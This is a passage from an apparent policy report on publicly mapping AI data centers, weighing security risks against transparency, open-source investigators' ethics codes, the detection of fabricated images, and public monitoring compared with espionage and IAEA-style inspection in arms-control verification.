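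In one clear case, plotters also used a public infrastructure map, although they were planning to attack the power grid, not data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Woman Pleads Guilty*, in January 2023 Sarah Beth Clendaniel sent an informant five links to the Open Infrastructure Map, each showing an electrical substation near Baltimore. She lived in the area and had told him eleven days earlier that she had identified possible targets. She used the map to show him which substations she meant, but she may have chosen them without it.

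Most of the serious American incidents in 2026 targeted people. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a reprinted Newsweek article, describes 13 shots fired into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data center. Four days later, prosecutors say, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned over death threats connected with a Stargate site there. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that courts had not yet decided the Indianapolis and Altman cases and that two incidents do not amount to a movement.

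The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found hundreds of threatening posts between July 2025 and July 2026, a small fraction of the opposition to data centers it collected. Most direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure. The vaguer threats, which seemed less credible, tended to mention "a data center" rather than a particular one, so their writers did not yet need a map.

Hiding data centers could also shift the danger to other targets. Veilleux-Lepage, who studies AI as a grievance behind political violence in *Beyond Misuse* (2026), told Newsweek that as executives hire guards, violence shifts to easier targets such as local officials, whose home addresses are public. If the same happens with data centers, keeping a site secret would not protect the councillor who approved it. A public tracker can record a council's vote without making the councillors easier to find.

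### Who would lose from secrecy

Residents would lose the most if the maps were restricted, because they have the fewest other sources. Campaigners in Memphis could challenge xAI's turbines only because they knew where the turbines were. Someone living next to a site needs its exact location, the owner's name and the planned power supply, but rarely a labelled picture of the equipment. Other projects also build on existing maps. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists Epoch AI's data as the baseline for a tracker of data centers and the government approvals for them.

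Regulators can demand documents from a company in their own area, but a county official may have no power to ask what the same company built in another state. Treaty partners can exchange confidential lists of declared sites, so they depend less on a public map. They would still want independent evidence about sites missing from the lists, and a country outside the exchange might have only public evidence.

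Maps can also make infrastructure safer. RAND noted that people use public geospatial information to protect and manage critical sites. A hospital or bank needs to know that two of its cloud providers share a location before it can plan for losing that location.

### For and against keeping locations secret

The case for secrecy rests on the size of the possible loss. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion. If publication raised the yearly chance of its total destruction by just one in 10,000, the expected loss would rise by $4.7 million a year, without counting lives. No one could measure such a small change in risk, so a lack of attacks traced to maps does not show that the maps are harmless. Publication is also permanent, because a company cannot move a data center once its location is known.

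Critics of secrecy reply that it would offer little protection. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centers as hard to conceal. Thousands of people may build, supply or drive past one, and many operators advertise their sites. Removing one map of such a site while others stay online mainly inconveniences honest users.

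Reinforced buildings and air defences can protect a data center even when attackers know where it is, but Brookings warns that they are expensive and may not reliably stop a long series of cheap drones. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would still have to release heat above ground, but outsiders would probably see less of the equipment they now count. Burying data centers could therefore reduce public monitoring more than any mapper's decision to withhold an address.

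Treating data centers as security sites can also reduce their critics' privacy. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports on a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centers. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes industry groups lobbying for "critical infrastructure" status and for AI companies and federal police to share more information about American citizens. Some of this may help stop people like Pendley, but most opponents of data centers are doing nothing illegal.

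Secrecy about a data center's location and owner is hard to justify once its builder has announced the site. The case for withholding some layout details is stronger, and the case for caution is strongest for sites that outsiders have only just discovered.

### Safeguards and what they cost

**Delayed release** works well for things that move, such as troops, but a building is in the same place when the delay ends. A delay could still protect details that soon go out of date, such as which building is about to open. A 90-day delay hinders monitors little during construction, but more once a site is running. In 90 days at peak speed, 100,000 H100e could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, some 1,500 times the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

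**Publishing less precise locations** would hinder someone who wanted a quick address, but it would not stop a patient searcher. Epoch AI found Amazon's Mississippi site when it knew only the county. People checking the map's claims would have to repeat the same search. At the lowest price FAS gives, one sharp satellite image of a circle 10 km in radius would cost about $4,700, compared with $375 for a square 5 km across, although checkers could first narrow the search with free images. Residents could not tell from the map whether the site was next to their school or on the other side of the county.

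Publishing images without labels seems to be a reasonable compromise on how much of a site's layout to reveal. The mapper could still publish the count of cooling units and the power estimate. Trained analysts could repeat the count, while an untrained attacker would learn less. But analysts who got a different count could not tell which units they and the mapper disagreed about. It would also be harder to catch mistakes like the one Epoch AI made when it confused two kinds of cooling equipment at Microsoft's Wisconsin site.

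**Restricted access** limits the full evidence to approved people, such as regulators, treaty inspectors and other researchers. This protects more detail than the other safeguards, but it gives someone the power to decide who counts as a legitimate critic. A Chinese analyst checking an American claim might be refused, or a resident suing the operator. Restricting access also comes too late for sites already on the map. Globaia holds a copy of Epoch AI's records that includes addresses, owners, chip types and dated construction notes, and Epoch AI could not recall every such copy.

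**Warning the operator** before publication limits other people's ability to check the findings the least, provided the publication date is set in advance. The operator can correct errors and improve its security. Software researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before revealing it, but a data center's owner can't change its location. An operator that was breaking a compute cap could also use the time to remove chips or seek a court order to block publication. In that case, researchers would do better to warn the body that enforces the cap instead.

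None of these measures would have done much against the attack on Amazon. They are more useful against attackers with less skill and patience, but only if other mappers adopt them too.

### What the mappers say

Epoch AI has chosen to be very open with its data. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says the project is for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. Anyone can download the whole dataset from Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025), and copy and redistribute it with credit. The methodology sets out no rule for withholding a location or a label. Since Epoch AI already marks some data center users as speculative, it could leave those names out. Outsiders would then find it somewhat harder to check a cap on one developer's total compute, but nobody could pick a target because of a tenant that might not be there.

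Patrick Quirk, who mapped 18,110 data centers of all kinds in 116 countries, addresses the objection more directly in *Everything Routes Through a Data Center* (2026). He says he wanted people to ask how these buildings are secured and what happens when one fails. He collected the data from public websites and argues that he revealed nothing the operators had not already published. This is a good defence of publishing individual addresses but a weaker defence of publishing the combined dataset, because he also says that cleaning and combining the records took more work than everything else.

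Quirk tried a form of restricted access himself. He posted his files on a public site under a licence that required permission to reuse them. A satellite company and a ratings agency studying water and heat stress both asked, and he always agreed. He concluded that the rule only delayed honest people, and dropped it in August 2026. His experience provides little evidence about systems that vet people before giving them access, since anyone could download his files.

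He also warns users not to rely on the map to locate a particular building. About 6,100 of the records give only city-level coordinates, and some points mark the middle of a state or country. This makes the map less useful to an attacker, but it endangers anyone at an address mistaken for a data center.

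## Professional standards for open-source investigators

Open-source investigators don't need a licence, so unlike doctors and lawyers, they can't lose one for bad work. Anyone with a browser and a credit card can buy a satellite image, count the cooling towers and publish the result. Someone who marks a private house as a data center can still be embarrassed into correcting the map.

The field has no licensing body partly because its members came from professions with conflicting rules. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* (Koenig, 2024) gives the example that journalists are often forbidden to disguise who they are, while human rights researchers may use invented online personas to protect themselves. Journalists in the United States are not licensed either. The Society of Professional Journalists has a code of ethics but notes that, under the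 First Amendment, it is not legally enforceable. Open-source investigators are therefore held accountable by voluntary codes, employers' rules, the threat of libel suits and criticism from one another.

### What the codes require

The most detailed code is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It says that investigators whose findings may end up in court should keep a record of their searches, test several explanations, collect only what they need and correct their errors. To save a web page as evidence, they should at least record its address, its source code and a dated capture of the whole page. They should also calculate a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and log everyone who handles the file afterwards.

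The protocol's definition of open-source information excludes anything an investigator learns by contacting people online. Messaging an electrician to ask what is inside a building therefore falls outside the definition, and it puts the electrician at more risk.

PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that these rules suit prosecutors but not reporters on a deadline, for whom a formal log of who handled each file would be "compliance theater". That is fair for most news stories, but evidence that a country has broken an AI agreement should probably meet something close to the court standard, because the accusation could be disputed for years.

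The Stanley Center, an American peace and security organisation, has focused on training analysts to make difficult decisions. In 2019 it held a workshop with Open Nuclear Network for people who study nuclear weapons using satellite images. According to the Center's *The Gray Spectrum* (2020), most participants had learned ethics on their own. One participant had obtained an image of the Fukushima nuclear plant two days after the 2011 tsunami. The damage looked far worse than the size of the Japanese government's evacuation zone implied, and she had four hours to decide what to do. She sent her findings to contacts in several governments and private organisations instead of publishing them.

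*Setting Your Moral Compass* (Hanham, 2022) presents practice cases based on 25 interviews with analysts. Readers identify the dilemma, gather the facts, weigh their options, test their choice on colleagues, then act and learn from the result. The process may help people who want to behave well, but it doesn't forbid anything.

Bellingcat's rules are stricter but apply only to its own staff and contributors. Under its *Editorial Standards & Practices*, researchers review each other's articles before publication. They can use an anonymous source only as a lead, which they must then confirm by methods that others could repeat. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes an internal ethics committee that logs its decisions as precedents for later cases.

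### Checking a claim about a secret data center

Suppose an anonymous account posts a satellite image of a large building beside an aluminium smelter and calls it a secret AI data center. An analyst wants to know whether the claim is true.

An investigator checking a claim begins by recording where each piece of information came from. Three websites repeat the claim, but all link back to the same account, so she counts them as one source. The account also links to a public tender for servers, and she saves a copy of the page and records the file's hash. A week later the tender disappears. She can use the hash to show that nobody has altered her copy since she made it. The hash can't show that the tender was genuine or that anyone delivered the servers, and a sceptic could still accuse her of changing the page before she saved it. A copy in an independent web archive would address that accusation.

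Next she looks for a second source. Suppose one in 50 large industrial buildings in the area is a data center, and cooling towers like these are ten times as common at data centers as at other buildings. Seeing the towers raises the chance that the building is a data center from 2% to 17%. An equally strong and independent clue, such as a row of backup generators, would raise it to 67%. A fourth website repeating the original post would leave it at 17%.

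The investigator also checks whether the claim is physically possible. If the claim is that the building uses 100 megawatts but its substation can supply only 20, the claim is wrong unless the site generates its own power.

If the claim holds up, the investigator has to say how confident she is in each part of it. ObSINT's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), written by a group of European and American practitioners, recommend grading the evidence behind every finding. For example, she may be certain that a building exists but only 67% confident that it is a data center. If 60% of such data centers contain AI chips, and there is a 50% chance that the owner has not declared this one to the authorities, the chance that it is a secret AI data center is only about 20%, though a headline would probably state it as fact.

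An outside reviewer may notice something the investigator could not. For example, someone who knows smelters might recognise that a site's towers cool the water used for casting metal. Epoch AI caught its own confusion over cooling equipment in Wisconsin because the result was absurd, but catching a less extreme error could easily have required a specialist. ObSINT recommends reviewers with different cultural as well as technical backgrounds, which would help with a tender in Chinese.

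The analyst should also give the owner a chance to reply before publication, unless the warning would help the owner hide a violation. The owner might produce a permit that explains the towers, or might lie, so the analyst has to check the reply like any other evidence.

An investigator who publishes a claim that turns out to be wrong should correct it wherever she made it, keep the old version visible and tell anyone who has copied her data. Bellingcat puts corrections at the bottom of the article, which is honest, but people who saw only a social media post will never read them. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project's *Corrections Policy* lets any reader report an error through a form, which asks for an explanation and supporting documents.

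### China's tunnels and the 3,000 warheads

The study of China's arsenal that NTI cited as a warning to analysts failed several of these checks. It became public in 2011. Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon official, and his students had collected material on China's military tunnels. They suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* describes this figure as 10 to 15 times most estimates.

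*No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011) disputes a study of China's arsenal and estimates that the country had about 240 warheads. Kristensen was impressed by the material the study had collected but found its total of 3,000 physically implausible, because that many warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and China had about 1.8. The study also identified a valley near Kunming as a missile base. Kristensen placed a picture of the missile's launcher over the satellite image and found the roads and tunnel entrances too narrow for it. He thought the site was more likely a munitions depot.

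Jeffrey Lewis traces the origins of the warhead figure in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). Karber had relied on Chinese blog posts that repeated a mid-1990s discussion on Usenet, an early internet forum. In that discussion, a mathematics professor had summarised a Hong Kong magazine article and mistakenly said it was based on a leaked Chinese military document. Lewis's colleague Gregory Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the magazine. Its numbers seemed to come from an American's 1986 article in *Navy International*.

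The tunnels were real, but they did not necessarily mean that China had a lot of weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) argued that China might well dig thousands of miles of tunnels to protect a small force. The United States had once planned to build 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles.

By then the error had spread. *Is China Hiding Up To 3,000 Nuclear Warheads?* (2011), a reposted Telegraph article, says the study had led to a congressional hearing before it was published. The Washington Post reported the claim even though Kulacki had talked to its reporter at length beforehand, and it did not print letters from Kulacki or Lewis. Kristensen expected readers to remember the headlines and forget the details. China has expanded its arsenal a lot since then, but the Federation of American Scientists' estimate for 2025 was still only about 600 warheads.

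Mistakes about people can do harm quickly. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly identified a missing student as one of the bombers. Koenig notes that this caused his family great distress.

### Fabricated images

The cover of the Berkeley Protocol shows a fake satellite image that Ahmed Elgamal made with AI software in 2020 or earlier. Such images have since become much easier to make, and people have used them in wars.

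In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, several news organisations used a video that appeared to show an Israeli strike blowing open the gate of Evin prison in Tehran. Israel had bombed the prison the day the video appeared, but Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later concluded that the video was almost certainly AI-generated and linked it to a network of fake accounts. A reporter who confirmed only that the strike had happened would not have discovered that the video was fake.

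In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, posted what it said were satellite images of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. AFP reported that someone had used AI to alter an older Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. The same cars were parked in the same places before and after the supposed strike.

Detection software is not reliable enough to settle such cases. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 study, tested detectors on fakes that people had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, freely available image detectors scored 45% lower than they had on older test sets. Commercial products did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Fakes have improved since then, and detectors may have too.

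Detectors have the same false-alarm problem as automated searches for data centers. If 20 out of 1,000 images are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes but flags 5% of the genuine images would flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine images.

Provenance tools show where a file came from. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of the device or software that made an image and of later edits. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with these credentials to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. A missing record proves little, because most genuine images never had one.

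Satellite images are easier to verify than phone videos because the company that took a genuine one normally keeps the original. An analyst can ask for the image's catalog number and buy the same picture from the supplier. She can also check free European images from the same week, which would show whether a large building exists but not whether someone had digitally added small cooling units to its roof. These checks became harder in 2026, when Planet withheld its images of the Middle East. The supplier's original is also the best rebuttal if a government dismisses a genuine image as AI-made.

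Investigators now use AI tools themselves. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* (2022) did not mention generative AI. The current version bans AI-generated text, images and video from its articles. Researchers may use AI to find a location or search a large dataset, but a human employee must verify the results and Bellingcat must tell readers that AI was used.

### Whether voluntary codes change behaviour

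The Stanley Center found "little evidence" that codes of conduct improve ethical practice, and some workshop participants thought codes were often little more than branding. Codes for open-source work are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on error rates.

Competition gives analysts a reason to ignore professional standards. In one of Hanham's cases, a student sees dark objects on a North Korean airstrip that could be preparations for a missile launch or just shipping containers. The American president is threatening a preemptive strike. The student has a single image, in which a measurement could be off by 1.4 metres, and he expects other groups to report the same thing within hours. If he waits for a second image, someone less careful may publish first and get the credit.

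It is not enough for most groups to be careful. If five groups study the same ambiguous image and each has a 10% chance of publishing a false claim, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. If four of them adopt a code that cuts their own risk to 2%, the chance falls to 17%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the group that did not join.

An open-source investigator may well be anonymous, with no employer to discipline them and the option of starting again under a new name. Some anonymous analysts have a reputation built on years of good work, so their followers can punish them by leaving. But a false claim can win an account more followers than it loses.

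Codes are more likely to work when breaking them has consequences. Open Nuclear Network decided to make its code a condition of employment. Workshop participants suggested that funders could favour trained analysts, and that an ombudsman could investigate complaints. Newspapers probably have the most influence, because they could refuse to report a finding unless the investigators published their sources and let an outsider check them. They would have to accept that a competitor would sometimes publish the story first.

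Formal accreditation would go further, but it could exclude the independent watchers whose work it is supposed to improve. Memphis residents could not have spent months qualifying before complaining about xAI's turbines. A Chinese researcher might need approval from a government that does not want the work done. If Western institutions set the exam, other countries would have a reason to reject the results. The Stanley Center also warned against letting a code become an elitist exercise.

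Credentials would not have prevented the warhead error either, since Karber was a professor and a former Pentagon official. According to Lewis, one of the Chinese bloggers Karber had relied on noticed that the Hong Kong magazine's numbers matched those in the American article. Requiring anyone who makes such a claim to publish the whole chain of sources would have done more good than a licence, and an amateur could comply as easily as a professor. Where publication could send a source to prison, a trusted reviewer could check the evidence privately.

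## What public watching can take over from espionage

Open-source research can replace espionage only by answering questions that would otherwise require a spy. A government worried about a rival's AI program would want to know where the rival's data centers are, how much compute and which chips they contain, and who uses them. It would also want to know what models the rival is training, how capable those models are, and what the rival's leaders intend.

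| Question | Public sources | Espionage | Inspection by consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the sites? | Good for the largest; poor for small or hidden ones | Can find hidden sites, but may miss some | Covers declared sites, and suspected ones if the agreement allows |
| How much compute? | IT power usually within a factor of 1.4; chips less certain | Exact, with the right document or informant | Inspectors can count the chips |
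| Which chips? | Sometimes, from tenders or company statements | Purchase records, staff | Inspectors can look, though serial numbers can be faked |
| Who uses them? | Only if someone publishes the contracts | Contracts, messages, staff | Company records, if the agreement covers them |
| What is being trained? | Very little before release | Stolen files, informants | Possible in principle; the best methods need more research |
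| How capable is it? | Anyone can test a released model | Internal test results or a stolen model | Inspectors can test unreleased models |
| What do leaders intend? | Speeches, budgets, laws | Private conversations, which may mislead | Very little |

Inspectors could start on the easier questions immediately. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. To check what a developer has trained, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning random segments of the declared training on trusted chips and checking whether the results match. A dishonest developer might still fake results that pass this check. The main difficulty in testing capabilities is making sure that inspectors get the model the developer really uses.

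The methods also differ in speed, cost and the trouble they can cause:

| Method | Delay | Cost | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Days for a known site; months or more for a new one | Low | Low during research, higher after publication |
| Espionage | Unpredictable | High | High if the rival catches the spy |
| Inspection by consent | Possibly years to negotiate, then perhaps a day's notice | Moderate | Low while both sides cooperate |

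Monthly sharp images of every site in Epoch AI's database would cost about $446,000 a year at the lowest price. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). It carried out more than 3,000 field checks in 2024, so if its budget was similar that year, each check cost about $50,000, including the work at headquarters. The United States budgeted about $106 billion for intelligence of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, but it does not publish how much of that was for intelligence on foreign AI.

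### Three possible effects on spying

Public research might replace some spying, direct spies to better targets, or increase spying by alarming governments. Suppose 100 people at an intelligence agency study a rival's AI program, and 30 of them search for data centers. Public researchers then take over enough of the search that the agency needs only 10 people for it. If the public research replaces spying, the agency cuts the team to 80. If it redirects spying, the team stays at 100, but 90 people now work on what happens inside the buildings. If it alarms politicians, they fund a team of 120.

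The best evidence would be the agency's staffing and instructions before and after a public discovery. Researchers would need to compare sites that had become public with equally important ones that only the agency knew about. If spying increased equally at both, publicity was probably not the cause. But agencies keep such records secret for decades, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence, such as total budgets, official statements and what captured spies were looking for. If spies stopped asking where data centers were and asked only about the models inside, that would suggest the agency had redirected its spying.

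### The Chinese missile silos

The best-known test so far came in June 2021, when researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California revealed that China was building 120 silos for nuclear missiles in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the center, had found them in commercial satellite images.

*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains how satellite images revealed the silos. They were spread over about 700 square miles, while a single sharp image covers only about 30. Planet's near-daily images covered the whole area at 3 metres per pixel, which was detailed enough to show the shelters over each hole. Eveleth recognised the shelters because China had used the same kind at a training area, where parts of a silo were visible outside. Construction had started in March 2020, about 15 months before the discovery,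 but most of it came after February 2021.

Within a month, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang. In August, Roderick Lee used free Sentinel-2 images to find what looked like a third in Inner Mongolia. Lee was not really an outsider, since he worked for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) put the total at 250 silos or more.

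American officials were pleased. US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, shared a news story about Hami and wrote that the public "has discovered what we have been saying all along", the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021) reported. Strategic Command's head, Admiral Charles Richard, encouraged people to keep looking and said "I usually have to pay someone to do that", according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*.

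The American government was still doing its own searching, although Richard's joke suggests that outside researchers could replace it. On the day he spoke, The Washington Times (2021) reported that American intelligence agencies had also identified the third field from satellite images. The researchers did save the Pentagon from having to publish evidence. The War Zone found it curious that the Pentagon left this to private groups when it could have released its own images.

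There is better evidence for redirection. In 2019 Kristensen described new silos at the training area, and the Pentagon credited his discovery in its report to Congress the next year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. In December 2025 the Pentagon said China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos (Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the report). The Federation of American Scientists regularly checks commercial images of all three silo fields but could not find enough evidence to confirm this. It thinks the Pentagon may have relied on informants or intercepted communications. Private analysts had found the silos, but it probably took spying to learn what was in them. Similarly, the public can likely find data centers, but learning about the models inside them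 will probably require espionage.

The silos also caused alarm. Richard called China's expansion "breathtaking", and the Pentagon was already using Chinese weapons as an argument for replacing its own. Lewis thought at the time that China might be building more silos than missiles, so an attacker would not know which silos to hit. Eveleth, who had studied the same images, was undecided.

*Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that American intelligence now believes about a third of the silos have missiles, so Lewis's theory is still possible. But the expansion was real. *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimated in 2021 that China had about 350 warheads, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) now estimates 620.

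Secret sources did not make official forecasts reliable either. Richard's successor said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*).

Overall, the silo case fits redirection best, though nobody outside the agencies knows whether the discovery led to more spying on China. In January 2024 the CIA's director, William Burns, wrote that the agency had, over two years, more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China. That increase is hard to reconcile with public watching replacing espionage on a large scale, but the United States had many other reasons to spy on China.

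### The IAEA in Iran

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using nuclear material to make them. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency compares each country's declarations with inspection results and with other information, such as trade data and commercial satellite images. Software collects possibly relevant items from open sources, and an analyst checks them. Inspectors also take samples, which can contain tiny particles of nuclear material that a country failed to declare.

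Events in Iran have shown how much the IAEA can learn from public sources without inspections. The agency withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They have since returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones.

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to inspect it. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) adds that images showed activity at the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but that inspectors would need access to confirm what it was for.

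After the war resumed, the IAEA used images to identify damage at Natanz and about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. However, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency could not provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 9,875 kg, including 441 kg enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. An AI model's weights would be even easier to move than uranium.

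The IAEA cannot even find one of the plants Iran has declared. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the June 2025 attacks, and inspectors had to cancel their first visit. Seventeen months later the IAEA still "does not know" exactly where the plant is, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. The offer suggests that commercial images were not enough for a government that badly wanted to locate the uranium. It does not prove that the loss of inspections led to more spying, because the war alone is reason enough for such an offer.

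### Baker's lessons for AI chips

Baker studied how governments have verified three kinds of agreement: those that stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system of each kind has no known major failures. But the strongest IAEA system has rarely faced a country with a secret weapons program, so its record is less impressive than it sounds.

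The IAEA's original, weaker inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to making a bomb before governments gave inspectors more power in the 1990s. At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the removal of the most sensitive material. It has no comparably thorough way of finding undeclared sites and depends mainly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker considers irreplaceable. Inspectors therefore use espionage to learn where to look, and can then produce findings that other countries believe.

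For AI, Baker focuses on agreements about training models with large numbers of specialised chips, and on checking compliance through security features in the chips. He concludes that if governments prepare, the foreseeable problems of checking could be no worse than those they have already managed with nuclear weapons. They would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and a limited inspection system set up early so they could expand it quickly in a crisis. Inspections might cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centers.

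The comparison is encouraging, but chips lack some properties that make nuclear material easy to check. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and particles can remain after someone has moved the material. An inspector would learn much less from an empty server rack about the chips it once held. Baker also notes that governments may be less willing to pay for verification if they consider AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

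### Countries without large spy agencies

Public sources are more useful to governments with few alternatives. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other out of self-interest. But a rival may have an interest in exaggerating, as the American claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes showed. A country such as Brazil could afford to buy satellite images and check for itself whether an alleged data center exists, even if it could not find out what the chips were doing.

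A treaty body has a similar problem. Baker points out that an accusation based entirely on one country's secret tip would not be credible, and that documents from a spy agency might be fake. The IAEA could openly tell Iran about the traffic at Isfahan because the traffic was visible in images that anyone could buy. It did not have to reveal a member's secrets or ask other members to trust them. The agency would still depend on the companies that sell the images and the governments that license them.

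An agreement would also make public discoveries more useful. An unannounced large data center usually breaks no rule today, but if a treaty required China to declare all its large data centers, even one undeclared center would be evidence of a violation. Declarations also force a cheat to tell more detailed lies. Baker cites Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite for hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents said it was for filtering acid.

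### What governments hide best

The most serious objection to relying on public sources is that they work worst on what a government most wants to hide. China made little effort to hide its missile silos. The shelters over the construction sites hid the details, but they also protected the work from cold and sandstorms, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. With 120 identical shelters spaced regularly, the field was much easier to recognise than a computer cluster in an ordinary warehouse would be.

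Public maps can still help with hidden sites, because an agency that no longer has to look for the obvious ones can spend more time on the rest. But officials may mistake a detailed map for a complete one. Suppose a country has 50 data centers, 10 of them secret, and public researchers find 90% of the open sites and 10% of the secret ones. Their map would show 37 of the 50 sites, or 74%, but only one of the secret ones. A government that cut back its spying because the map looked nearly three-quarters complete would weaken its best means of finding the other nine secret sites.

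## Public and secret evidence as grounds for sanctions, sabotage or attack

A government that finds a secret data center still has to convince others that it exists and that it breaks an agreement. Sanctions work poorly if other countries keep trading with the accused. A country can carry out sabotage or an air strike alone, but if it cannot explain why, it may look like the aggressor.

### The disclosure dilemma

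The political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state that reveals a rival's violation may win support for punishing it, which they call an incrimination benefit. But the revelation may also show how the state found out, which would help the rival and others hide better in future, and they call this an adaptation cost. The dilemma arises only when both are present. A government that can make its case with a photograph anyone could have bought reveals very little about its intelligence methods.

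During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders then knew which graves to return to and scattered the evidence. Blacking out the sensitive parts of a document rarely solves this problem, because governments have reasons to lie and readers can't check what is missing.

Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body receive the secrets, check them and publish only its conclusions. After the tribunal for Yugoslavia wrote rules to protect confidential material, the United States gave it intelligence that helped to indict Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019), a separate study of nuclear cases, found that as the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer undeclared nuclear facilities. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the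 1990s, so confidentiality may be only part of the reason.

States can still choose which secrets to hand over, which lets them influence whom the body investigates. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers such sharing risky for both sides but critical to verification. Leaks are one of the risks. In 2012 someone gave the Associated Press a graph that supposedly showed Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion, and outside physicists soon noticed that its numbers were inconsistent. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer if it did not vet such material rigorously.

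Governments sometimes keep a violation secret even when they could prove it. For Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, the two researchers used declassified documents to study how the United States handled 13 nuclear programs. They expected it to conceal a violation if it thought that the violator would not back down and that publicity would lead other countries to copy it. All 13 cases fit:

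| | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of copying** | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Brazil, Argentina |
| **High risk of copying** | Publicised: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's bomb in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The perfect fit is a little less impressive than it looks, because the researchers decided which category each country belonged in. The categories also reflect what American officials believed at the time, and North Korea did not actually back down.

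When private researchers find a secret AI project and publish what they found, governments can no longer choose to keep it secret. If the project's owner then refuses to stop, rivals may feel they need one too. But Carnegie and Carson also warn that when governments often conceal violations, countries come to doubt that anyone is enforcing the rules.

### The photographs of Cuba

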